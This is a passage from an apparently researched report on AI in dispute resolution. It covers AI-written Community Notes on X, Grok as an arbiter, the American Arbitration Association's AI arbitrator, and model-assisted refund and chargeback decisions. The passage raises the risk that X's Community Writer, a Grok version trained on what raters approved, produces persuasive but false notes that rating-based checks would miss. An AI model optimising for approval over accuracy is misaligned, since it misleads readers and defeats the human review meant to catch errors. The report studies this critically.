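In a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between notes, the AI notes' advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. This weakens the claim that the AI notes have broad appeal, because the bridging algorithm requires approval from both sides.

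The researchers' other method kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. They ran the scoring algorithm again on these ratings. The model's notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. The algorithm would have shown 2.4 percent of the model's notes and 1.9 percent of the human notes, but this difference was not statistically significant.

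Other comparisons gave mixed results. Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X showed 21.6 percent of the model's notes and 22.8 percent of the human notes. For notes written within half an hour of each other, the figures were 21.6 and 20.7 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the model's notes had significantly higher scores in the half-hour comparison. Across all pairs of notes on the same post, the model's note outscored the human one 52.3 percent of the time, but only 46.4 percent when each post counted equally. Overall, a fairly cheap system from 2025 wrote notes that raters liked about as much as human notes, and perhaps a little more.

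The model's most distinctive fault was correcting posts that needed no correction. When raters were at least partly critical of a note, they marked it "note not needed" in 42.5 percent of cases for the model's notes, compared with 26.0 percent for human notes. The model had often taken a joke or an opinion literally.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026, looks much more favourable to the models. It covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. X showed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. Among notes that raters either approved or rejected, they approved 88.8 percent of the AI notes and 68.5 percent of the human ones.

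R Street, a US think tank, opposes European-style regulation of content moderation. It wants federal law to override state AI rules in this area and Congress to preserve Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The study presents its results as support for these positions, but its data are public, so anyone can check the counts.

The 18.0 and 8.9 percent rates are not directly comparable, because human writers labelled 17.6 percent of their notes "not misleading" and AI writers can't submit such notes. X doesn't display these notes, however highly people rate them. Leaving them out raises the human rate from 8.9 to about 10.9 percent. These notes probably also lower the human approval rate among notes that received a verdict, because they can receive a negative verdict but never a positive one.

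AI writers also work from a list of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including cryptocurrency spam, where few others will rate the note. In Li and Bakker's sample, where both wrote on posts from that list, X showed 18.0 percent of the human notes, twice the human rate in R Street's data. This suggests that the choice of posts explains much of the gap. R Street also compares AI accounts that have passed an entry test with all human writers, whatever their record.

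Neither evaluation measures accuracy directly. Li and Bakker offer some indirect evidence. Critical raters tagged the model's notes and the human ones as "incorrect" at about the same rate, and the model cited somewhat more reliable sources. This is somewhat reassuring, but a rater may not notice an error in a well-written note.

### Who controls the supply of notes

In November 2025, eight bots wrote about 10 percent of notes, according to CJR. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all notes X displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. It attributed this to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street also said small operators ran the most productive accounts, although it acknowledged in the same study that it could not determine who ran them.

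Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that their own Community Writer, which operates through several accounts, is by far the largest AI writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown. Some of the output that outsiders attributed to hobbyists may therefore have come from the team that runs the system.

That team now runs the vote and also writes most of the notes that pass it. As precautions, the team has published the Community Writer's code and made it use the same public interface and quotas as everyone else's AI writers. But a slant in one model's choice of topics or sources would now affect half of the notes that readers see. The bridging algorithm would probably block a note with an obvious political slant, but it can't make up for notes that the model never writes.

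The Community Writer also makes the risk of persuasive but false notes less hypothetical, because one of its two writing models is a version of Grok, X's chatbot, trained on what raters found helpful in the past. Miller and colleagues evaluate it by ratings, views and speed, none of which would reveal a convincing falsehood. They cite Allen and colleagues, who found that 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. However, people wrote those notes, not a model trained to maximise a score.

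R Street found that human writers kept producing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month until March 2026, while AI output grew from almost nothing to about 8,000. AI writers have since become much more dominant. In June 2026, 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need for an alternative. It is also possible that those people had stopped trying, or that no human would have covered those posts anyway.

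Volunteers' time is still scarce, so R Street proposes that models help rate notes. Several models, trained on past ratings, would represent different political viewpoints. Their votes would be labeled and count for less than human votes. This would get more notes through the queue, but it would weaken the argument for letting models write notes. A simulated conservative and a simulated liberal may agree because both come from similar models, and the algorithm would then treat their agreement as agreement across political viewpoints.

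Models already influence which notes appear by predicting how raters will vote. The Community Writer filters its own drafts with programs that estimate whether raters will approve them. In June 2026, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts in X's largest feed of candidate posts and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. Raters approved notes on 946. Another program monitors incoming ratings and can delete a note after only three ratings if it looks likely to fail. These programs save volunteers time, and people still have to approve every note that appears. But models discard most drafts before any volunteer sees them, so volunteers have much less control over which notes are left out.

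X has also tried giving people more influence over the drafting. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, Grok writes a draft and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the feedback improved the drafts, but only 1.8 percent of these notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1 percent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 percent of human ones. The collaborative notes attracted a median of five raters, half the number a note effectively needs. Most were on posts that had no other note, so they may also have been harder cases. A model selects which suggestions to adopt, and it incorporated only 4 percent of those that objected to the use of AI.

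### Asking Grok who is right

Users on X can also skip the vote and question Grok directly by tagging it in a reply. Grok usually answers publicly within seconds. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used another model, Gemma 3, to sort 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025 by purpose. In 17.8 percent of them, the user wanted Grok to verify a claim. Another 12.5 percent fell under "debate", which includes the question "Who is right?" but also requests for Grok's opinion on football players. Real disputes therefore make up less than 12.5 percent of the exchanges, though their number is probably still large.

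*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled requests to Grok from January and February 2026, such as "is this true?", and checked which of the posts in question had a displayed Community Note. Of the 29,294 posts Grok had answered questions about, 968 (3.3 percent) had one.

Grok can also publicly confirm that a user accused of lying was right. Of the posts on which it gave a plain verdict, it judged 51.4 percent to be true. Community Notes has no way to display that result, so only other volunteers saw the notes written to defend accurate posts. The best outcome it can offer a falsely accused user is that no note appears.

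Grok's answers appear without anyone's approval, while an AI-written note must first be approved by people with different viewpoints, who can check its links. Every AI note in R Street's data contained at least one link, but only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Grok's error rate is uncertain. Wack and Warren cite a test by Renault and colleagues on 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3 percent of the time, so the result reflects the difficulty of the posts as much as Grok's performance, and current versions may do better. In Wack and Warren's own check, a search-based model from Perplexity agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false"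 ones, although two models can make the same mistake.

Grok's replies usually reach few people, while X shows an approved note to everyone who sees the post. A wrong reply is less worrying in that it misleads fewer readers, but in a quarrel those few may be the only ones who matter. If the buyer of the chipped lamp asks Grok under the seller's post whether the seller is a crook, the buyer has picked the judge, worded the question and chosen the moment. The seller can object or ask Grok again, but there is no vote on Grok's reply as there is on a note.

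In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6 percent of the human-written Community Notes linked to a Grok answer as a source. X also uses requests such as "is this true?" to help select posts for AI writers. In both cases, people at least vote on the note before X displays it.

Private disputes seldom get a displayed note. A note needs about ten ratings, and few strangers will spend time on a dispute over a 200-dollar lamp. Wack and Warren's full sample included 5,384 replies in conversations, where most arguments take place, and only one had a displayed note.

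## How an AI arbitrator produces an award

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private decision-maker, instead of a court, settle their dispute. The arbitrator's award binds both parties. Courts usually enforce it and can overturn it only on narrow grounds.

Filing a claim with the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator costs 2,500 dollars, so the dispute over the chipped lamp is too small for it. Suppose instead that a roofing company finds rotten boards under an old roof, replaces them and bills the main contractor an extra 40,000 dollars. Their contract requires a signed change order before extra work begins. The contractor's site manager only sent a text message telling the roofer to go ahead and leave the paperwork for later, and the contractor now refuses to pay.

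### From filing to award

The association opened the system on November 3, 2025. According to its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the first version accepted only construction cases with two parties and no live testimony. Bridget McCormack, the association's president at the time, explained in *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* that "AI Arbitrator" is shorthand for a series of agents, AI programs that each handle part of the process.

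Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides must agree to let the AI make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The contractor has ten business days to agree to this process. If the contractor refuses, the association refunds the roofer's fee, and the case moves to the ordinary process if the contract already provides for arbitration by the association. The parties can also agree at the start that the award will only be advisory.

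The roofer then has ten business days to upload a written statement, evidence and legal authorities. The contractor has ten to answer, and the roofer has ten more to reply. If the contractor files nothing, the case still goes ahead. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions, so they can't consider the text message if neither side uploads it.

The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries. The AI then writes an account of the whole case, including the parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. The parties can comment on this account, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.

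This second check could decide the roofer's case. If the AI states the issue as "Did the contractor sign a change order?", the roofer loses. If it also asks "Did the contractor give up the right to insist on one?", the text message becomes the most important exhibit. A roofer without a lawyer may not notice if the second question is missing.

The AI also selects the human arbitrator who will check its work, from the association's national roster. The rules don't explain how it chooses. This arrangement is a little odd, but it would be harmless if the method were neutral, such as matching the arbitrator's expertise to the case. The arbitrator must disclose anything that might raise doubts about their impartiality, and a party can object on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence.

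Next, the AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses them, and takes the arbitrator's feedback on the analysis. It then drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and the division of costs. The lawyer Dominic Sinnott asked how much discretion the arbitrator has over the draft. At least on paper, the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part before signing it.

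| What the AI produces | Roofer and contractor | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of claims, exhibits and law | Confirm or edit them | Can use them to review the case |
| Account of the case, issues and timeline | Comment on it | Reviews it with their comments |
| Analysis of the key issues | Never see it | Reviews it and gives feedback |
| Draft award | Never see it | Approves, edits or rewrites it |

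Three people can therefore catch a misread exhibit, but only the arbitrator can catch a bad legal argument before the award is final. Parties in an ordinary arbitration don't usually see a draft either, but the arbitrator has normally worked through the argument personally. When an AI does the analysis, the parties may be the people most likely to spot a flaw in it, yet they don't see it until the award is final.

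Once the arbitrator has signed, the parties have ten business days to ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator can fix an award that gives the roofer 4,000 dollars because someone dropped a zero, but can't reconsider the merits. If the roofer gets nothing because the AI misapplied the law and the arbitrator missed the mistake, the roofer has to go to court, and courts seldom overturn an award for an error of law.

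### What the association has published

In *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the association said it had trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. It built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, which excerpts a feature from The Verge, the system uses OpenAI's models.

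It's unclear what "trained" means here. The American Arbitration Association may have adjusted a model's internal numbers, or it may have used the awards to write prompts and build a library of documents for the model. In the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, its technology chief, Diana Didia, mentions both carefully engineered prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A bias would be much easier to find in a prompt, which staff can read and correct, than in a model whose internal numbers were adjusted using 1,500 awards.

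It is reasonable to worry that an AI arbitrator will learn past arbitrators' habits from its training data. Gorer (2026) points out in *AI Arbitration* that awards are often confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the training set is balanced. If past arbitrators tended to enforce change-order clauses strictly, the AI may do so too, and its awards could then reinforce the pattern.

The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator saves 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. It published nearly the same figures in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025 and attributed them to "early testing". This was before the launch, so those earlier figures cannot have come from completed cases. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued an award as of March 2026, partly because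 both parties must agree to use it. The association now describes the figures as "early results", but doesn't give the number of cases or explain which costs it compared.

The time estimates are also inconsistent. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), another law firm's article, reports the association's projection that a small documents-only case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent and about twice the advertised saving. If the parties use all the time that the rules allow, the initial response and the three submissions alone take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The projection therefore seems to assume that the parties file early.

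The association has described how it monitors the system's accuracy, but not the results. Didia says it continuously scores the system's performance, watches for deterioration and sends problems to the responsible staff. But the association's announcements, rules and answers to common questions contain no error rate or figure for how often the AI's draft matches what an arbitrator would have decided alone. The association must have some figures like these if it scores performance, and parties would learn much more from them than from another description of its governance.

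The association has since opened the system to commercial disputes as well as construction ones, but it still handles only two-party cases decided on documents alone. The association doesn't appear to have published a count of awards, so the system may be deciding cases regularly by now, or it may have expanded to commercial disputes before deciding many construction ones.

The American Arbitration Association has also released the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision based on that party's submission alone. The association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* presents it as a tool for planning and settlement. Quinn Emanuel says it uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI arbitrator. If so, a party could presumably run several versions of its argument through the simulator and submit the one that did best. Either side could do this, but a large contractor is more likely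 to have staff who will think of it.

No challenge to one of the system's awards seems to have become public. That is weak evidence of quality, because the proceedings are confidential and there may be few awards. The best-known American lawsuit about AI in arbitration, LaPaglia v. Valve, concerned an arbitrator whom the plaintiff accused of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024, before the AI arbitrator existed. As Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports, a federal court dismissed it in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, so the court never ruled on whether using AI was acceptable. (In Canada, a decision did set aside an award for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.)

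### Models and judges on the same case

Without accuracy figures from the association, the most useful evidence comes from experiments that gave models the same cases as human judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which paired a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it.

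Legally, the decision should have depended on precedent and not on the defendant's likeability. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Students in the original experiment had behaved similarly, but the judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with limited success.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), asked GPT-5 to decide which state's law should govern a claim about a car accident, a more ordinary problem that 61 federal judges had also faced. Some versions used a rule, which ties the answer to a specific fact such as where the accident happened. Others used a standard, which calls for a broader judgment, such as which state has the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 percent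 of the time.

Some of the 48-point gap between the judges and the model may come from the scoring. When the law is a standard, reasonable judges can disagree about the correct result, and a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion that the law allows. The judges were also taking part in an experiment, with no real parties and limited time. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, and the result is good evidence that a strong model can apply a clear legal rule to a clear set of facts.

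Real disputes are often less clear than the car accident. On the split federal appeals described earlier, GPT-4o often named different winners in different runs. So it could be unaffected by a defendant's charm and still give inconsistent answers when the legal arguments were close. GPT-5 and later models may be more consistent, but a perfect score on the car accident doesn't show that they are.

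If the arbitrator follows the rules strictly, the roofer will probably lose, because the contract required a signed change order and there wasn't one. The contractor could fairly argue that both companies agreed to this clause to avoid this kind of dispute, and priced the job accordingly. A strict arbitrator makes contracts more predictable, so people can settle more disputes without filing a claim. Strictness also protects a party who is right but unpleasant or bad at writing.

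The roofer would reply that the contractor asked for the work, kept the new boards and then relied on a formality. In many legal systems, a party can lose the right to insist on a formality by acting as if it didn't matter. A good formalist would apply this exception too, since it is part of the law. The danger is that an arbitrator will apply the most explicit rule in the file and overlook the exception, especially if neither party raised it.

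Arbitration law mostly favours a formalist approach. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, a tribunal may decide by its own sense of fairness instead of by law only if the parties expressly authorise it. But the tribunal must also take trade customs into account. If site managers on construction projects routinely approve small extras by text message and sign the paperwork afterwards, that custom is relevant. An experienced construction arbitrator might already know about it, but an AI arbitrator could consider it only if it was covered in the training data or the parties' submissions.

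Svetlana Gitman of the association described the system as "designed to replicate a human judgment" (Mayer Brown, 2025). In *Judge AI*, however, prompting did little to make GPT-4o decide like human judges. Newer models and 1,500 examples may do better. It's also not obvious that the association should copy everything human decision-makers do, since sympathy influenced the federal judges' decisions.

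Even two versions of the same model can differ in how strictly they apply the law. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, each decided the same 99 disputes between consumers and a platform. The two versions agreed on 88. Ten of the other 11 changed from a consumer win to a platform win, and the platform's overall win rate rose from 86 to 95 percent. If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur about 1.2 percent of the time.

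The newer version applied the burden of proof more strictly, expecting claimants to prove their case from the documents in the record. This may well be the better reading of the law. But a consumer who filed a claim the week before the upgrade could have won, while another who filed the same claim with the same evidence the week after could have lost, even though the rules had not changed.

The AI arbitrator could have the same problem. The association's rules guarantee that the version of the rules in force on the filing date will govern the case, but they make no such guarantee about the version of the model. Didia rightly acknowledges that systems need revalidation when the underlying model changes, but average accuracy could stay the same after an upgrade even if all the new mistakes hurt claimants.

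The restriction to documents avoids some of the hardest judgments. It eliminates live witnesses, but people can still contradict each other on paper, so it doesn't eliminate every case that turns on witness testimony or credibility, although Gitman says it does. If the site manager signs a statement that the text message referred to a different repair, someone has to decide whether to believe it, and the arbitrator can't watch the site manager answer questions about it. The association can remove unsuitable cases from the platform, and a dispute that depends on this statement would be a good candidate.

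### Does the human arbitrator secure the quality?

The association relies on the human arbitrator to catch the AI's mistakes, but it describes the AI in different ways. Its public page presents the AI mainly as a tool for analysis and summary that makes no decisions, while under its rules the parties consent to a preliminary decision by the AI. Didia is the most direct, and says the system goes further than ordinary legal software by performing substantive legal analysis and proposing outcomes that arbitrators must validate. That description fits the procedure best, because the AI has already proposed an outcome by the time the arbitrator considers who should win.

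The arbitrator reviews the issues before the AI drafts the award, which is a strength of the design because the arbitrator can add the roofer's missing question about whether the contractor gave up the right to a signed change order. The draft also cites the record, so the arbitrator can check that the text message says what the AI claims. An exhibit that the AI left out is much harder to notice, because there is no citation to follow. The arbitrator would have to read the submissions independently to find it, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* (2025) treats scrutiny of the underlying case material as essential to the safeguard.

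The deadline and the fee both discourage that. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and the $2,500 fee has to cover the association's administration as well as the arbitrator's pay. At $400 an hour, the entire fee would buy just over six hours of an arbitrator's time, even if the association kept nothing. That may be plenty for a short contract and a few text messages, but a construction dispute can easily involve hundreds of pages of invoices and site reports.

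The advertised time savings depend on how long the human arbitrator spends reviewing the case. An arbitrator who reads the whole file and reaches an independent answer saves the time it takes to write an award, but not the time it takes to decide the case. Larger savings require the arbitrator to trust the AI's summaries, which is reasonable only if the summaries are reliable.

People tend to trust such help too much. Gorer cites behavioural research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and warns that arbitrators could become reviewers instead of independent adjudicators. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) raises the same concern. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a usually reliable computer aid. When the aid failed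 to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

Results from students watching gauges may not apply to an arbitrator who reads contracts, has decades of experience, signs the award and has a reputation to protect. But experience may not help much with a fluent draft that reaches a plausible result, since nothing in it looks like a mistake. Nobody seems to have tested how often arbitrators catch errors in this system's drafts, and the protection their review provides depends largely on that rate.

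A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the AI's draft reaches the wrong result with probability e. The arbitrator catches a fraction c of the wrong drafts, and mistakenly changes a fraction w of the right ones. The share of awards that are wrong is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose 10 percent of drafts are wrong and the arbitrator mistakenly changes 2 percent of the right ones. An arbitrator who catches 80 percent of the wrong drafts reduces the error rate to 3.8 percent. One who catches only 10 percent of them raises it to 10.8 percent, slightly worse than signing every draft unread.

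The association replies that arbitrators who work on these cases receive special training in reviewing AI-generated analysis. Didia says the interface helps them see the whole case without missing critical details and encourages them to question and override the AI. She adds that human decision-makers suffer from fatigue, bias and time pressure, while the AI reads every line and checks that the analysis is consistent.

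The fair comparison, which critics of the system sometimes forget, is with an arbitrator working alone, who may also skim the invoices when tired or rushed. If that arbitrator would get 12 percent of cases wrong, the roofer should prefer the AI's 10 percent error rate, even if the reviewer is careless. But this argument relies on the AI's accuracy and doesn't show that human review helps. Arbitrators who are too tired and rushed to decide cases well will probably also miss the errors in a polished draft.

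*The AI Arbitrator*, a commentary the American Arbitration Association published in May 2026, answers the objection that arbitrators will rubber-stamp the AI's drafts. The author prefers to believe that arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That is plausible for the first few dozen cases, but less so by the five-hundredth, when the work is routine and the previous fifty drafts were fine. The author also admits not knowing whether AI can yet decide any type of arbitral dispute, which is unusually frank for an article on the provider's own website.

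Some of the arbitrators know the system well. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Mike Pipkin describes testing its outputs and reasoning with other construction lawyers during 2025. The developers took up their suggestions week after week, and Pipkin went from sceptic to supporter. The association now lists Pipkin among the system's arbitrators. An arbitrator who has seen the AI fail in testing should be better at spotting the same failures in a real case, but may also be inclined to trust a system they helped to improve.

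The association could publish how often arbitrators change the AI's proposed outcome, which Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* predicts parties will want to know. That figure would help, but it wouldn't show how many errors arbitrators miss. A rate of 2 percent could mean that only 2 percent of drafts were wrong and arbitrators caught them all, or that 20 percent were wrong and arbitrators caught one in ten, leaving 18 percent of awards wrong.

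The association could tell these apart by giving the same files to two groups of arbitrators, one with the AI's draft and one without, and comparing the results. It could also plant errors in some drafts of old cases, such as a missing exhibit or a misapplied clause, and count how many the reviewers find. Both tests could use past cases, and the association already has a large archive of them and a panel of trained reviewers.

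A losing party can't run such a test. Under the rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any lawsuit about the arbitration. The roofer will receive a signed award with brief reasons, and will probably never learn whether the arbitrator spent six hours or ten minutes on the file.

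## How models handle customer and prediction-market disputes

Arbitration is too expensive for the dispute over the chipped lamp. The buyer's realistic options are to file a claim with the marketplace or complain to the bank that issued the card. Companies have added AI to both processes, though it often has a smaller role than deciding who wins.

### The path of a small claim

The buyer opens a claim and uploads the photograph of the chipped lamp. The marketplace asks the seller to respond, and the seller may add a photograph of the packed lamp. Software then proposes an outcome, such as a full refund, and either carries it out or sends the case to an employee. If the buyer wins, the marketplace refunds the 200 dollars, usually at the seller's expense. A language model could run the initial chat, summarise the thread, compare the photographs, propose the refund or write the explanation.

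For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers about how refund disputes work on Taobao, Pinduoduo, Douyin and other Chinese sites. The buyer first complains in a chat, which a chatbot or an employee answers. The platform's software monitors the chat and may approve a refund when it detects certain keywords, sometimes without the merchant noticing. Otherwise, the merchant can ask for evidence and then accept or refuse the refund request. If the merchant refuses, the buyer can ask the platform to decide, and human reviewers handle the cases the software doesn't settle.

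Much of this automation is simpler than a language model. One platform worker said that some claims of up to 20 yuan (about three dollars) are approved automatically. Another said the system sets a compensation range that staff stay within. Interviewees also complained that the platforms' chatbots used text templates and couldn't examine photographs.

Many Chinese platforms allow "refund-only" claims, in which the buyer gets the money back and keeps the goods. This makes sense for goods not worth returning, such as rotten fruit, but the decision may depend entirely on photographs, which buyers can now fake with an image generator. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a clothing seller who agreed to a refund if the buyer cut up the garment. The buyer's photograph showed suspiciously neat zigzag cuts, and the garment's bow and pattern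 were missing. When the seller pointed this out, the buyer dropped the claim, then filed it again the next day, and the platform paid. The article also reports that a court in Hunan convicted a man of fraud over more than 100 refund claims using AI-made pictures of rotten durians and other fruit.

Taobao and Tmall have responded to fraudulent refund claims with a model that helps merchants identify AI-made or altered pictures, according to the OECD's *Taobao and Tmall Deploy AI to Combat Fraudulent Refunds with Fake Images* (2026). The model would need a low rate of false alarms, since each one casts suspicion on an honest buyer. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which human judges were right about such images only 61 percent of the time, so people aren't a reliable check on the model.

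The interviews are weak evidence about how common fraud is, because the researchers chose people who had dealt with refund fraud and spoke to no buyers. Some photographs that merchants called fake may have been real pictures of damaged goods. The interviews are better evidence about procedure, since merchants and platform staff described the same automatic approvals.

Wu Shenkuo, a law professor quoted in Workers' Daily, would let software make the first decision on small, ordinary claims. Claims involving large orders, new accounts or frequent refunders would go to a person, who would compare the shipping video, the original product pictures and the courier's records. This seems sensible, because in the lamp dispute a video of the packing would be more useful than further argument about who is lying.

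### Card disputes

A buyer who paid by card can also ask the bank to reverse the payment, called a chargeback. The merchant can challenge it, which the industry calls "representment" (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Visa (2026) reports that its network processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019. In April 2026, the company announced six new or improved tools for handling them.

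One tool uses generative AI to write the merchant's reply and estimates the merchant's chance of winning. Another summarises the merchant's documents for an analyst at the cardholder's bank. So one model may write the lamp seller's defence and another may summarise it before anyone at the bank reads it. If the summary leaves out that the packing photograph shows a different lamp, the analyst may never notice.

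These claims come from Visa, which sells the tools, and its announcement gives no accuracy figures. Two of the six tools were still in pilot. The announcement is good evidence that Visa sells AI to both merchants and banks, but not that the AI improves decisions.

### Who runs the judge and who pays

A marketplace that decides between a buyer and a seller may not be neutral. It has no claim to the disputed money and needs both buyers and sellers over time, but it may need one group more than the other. If the seller pays the refund, ruling for the buyer costs the marketplace little and keeps a customer happy. If the marketplace pays, every ruling for a buyer costs it money. The marketplace could tilt the same model toward either side by changing one sentence in the prompt.

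The merchants Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that unclear cases usually went to the buyer. Merchants bear the losses from refund-only claims and can't opt out. They also said that platform software flags their negative messages, and according to one, many merchants now signal frustration with a generic emoji, such as a smiley face. Merchants have an obvious interest in making these complaints, but a platform worker supported their account of unclear cases, saying that staff approved a claim if they couldn't find a problem with it.

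An outside body may be unable to help a user who loses a dispute. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service considered a complaint from an eBay seller whose buyer had received a refund and kept the item. The ombudsman found that eBay's marketplace business had decided the claim under its money-back guarantee, but the ombudsman could rule only on complaints about eBay's payments company, a separate, regulated business. In another ombudsman case, about a payment dispute outside the guarantee, the payments company said it had no control over the result.

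The conflict of interest is sharper when the company is one of the parties. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) describe a system for appeals by sellers whom a large e-commerce platform has restricted. The platform accuses the seller, imposes the restriction and decides the appeal. Two of the three researchers work at Amazon, but the paper doesn't name the platform.

The system runs on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and has been in use since January 17, 2026. It finds similar past appeals and works out which checks the human reviewers performed in them, such as confirming an invoice with a supplier. It then looks for evidence to support the same checks in the new case. If the evidence for a critical check is missing, the system asks for it instead of guessing. Any judge of small claims should be able to do the same, for example by asking the seller in the lamp dispute for proof of how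 the lamp was packed before ruling on the refund.

Over four weeks, the system matched the human reviewer's decision in 132 of 136 appeals. Du and colleagues stress that it never reinstated a seller whom the reviewers kept blocked, but their published scores imply that it rejected one of the 48 sellers whom the reviewers reinstated. That is a low error rate, and a second human reviewer might well have made more such mistakes. In the other three mismatches, the system asked for more information where the reviewer had rejected the appeal.

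Still, the choice of which error to emphasise seems to reflect the platform's interests. Reinstating a fraudster hurts the platform and its customers, while blocking an honest business mostly hurts that business. The 97 percent agreement is also with the platform's own reviewers, who apply its policy.

Companies could make this conflict easier to assess by publishing how often each side wins, broken down by who pays. If buyers won 90 percent of similar claims when the seller paid and 50 percent when the marketplace did, the gap would be hard to attribute to the quality of the photographs.

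### Models and a jury of shoppers

A marketplace can also let its users decide disputes. *年轻人迷上在线“断案”* (2024), a Chinese newspaper feature, reported that tens of thousands of people were voting on disputes in food-delivery and second-hand shopping apps. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,000 disputes from an unnamed e-commerce platform where 17 users vote on each case. Sellers won 62.6 percent of them. This contrasts with the merchants' complaints about automated refunds, but the process was different and the mix of cases probably was too.

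The researchers then tested whether models could predict the jury's verdict. Each case contained the chat history and an average of 14 images and about one video. The single models' rate of agreement with the jury ranged from 41 percent (Llama 3.2 90B Vision) to 64 percent (Gemini 3 Pro), with GPT-5.2 at 48 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 at 59 percent. Always answering "the seller", regardless of the evidence, would have scored about 63 percent, so none of these models did meaningfully better than that.

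The models also favoured buyers, which the overall scores do not show. Assuming sellers won the same share of the test cases as of the whole collection, Gemini 3 Pro sided with about 82 percent of winning buyers but only 53 percent of winning sellers. Buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence as sellers, which may have influenced the model more than the jurors. The models may also have lacked information about the platform's conventions. When the researchers added rules to a smaller model's prompt, its accuracy rose from 54 to 59 percent. A marketplace that installed a model without testing for this bias could favour buyers unintentionally.

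CyberJurors is a simulated jury built on that smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each of its 17 simulated jurors identifies the point in dispute, picks out the relevant evidence, compares the two sides and votes. The jurors also see similar past cases and a summary of each other's reasons, and can vote again. The system agreed with the real jury 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 52.9 percent for the same model working alone, but used roughly 70 times the computation, measured by the amount of text processed. The tilt also reversed to favor sellers. By the same calculation, the simulated jury sided with 82 percent of winning sellers and 58 percent of winning buyers.

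This research test compared models' answers with the majority view of 17 shoppers, and some votes split 11 to 6. A model could disagree with the majority and still be right about the lamp.

### The winner, the demands and the arguments

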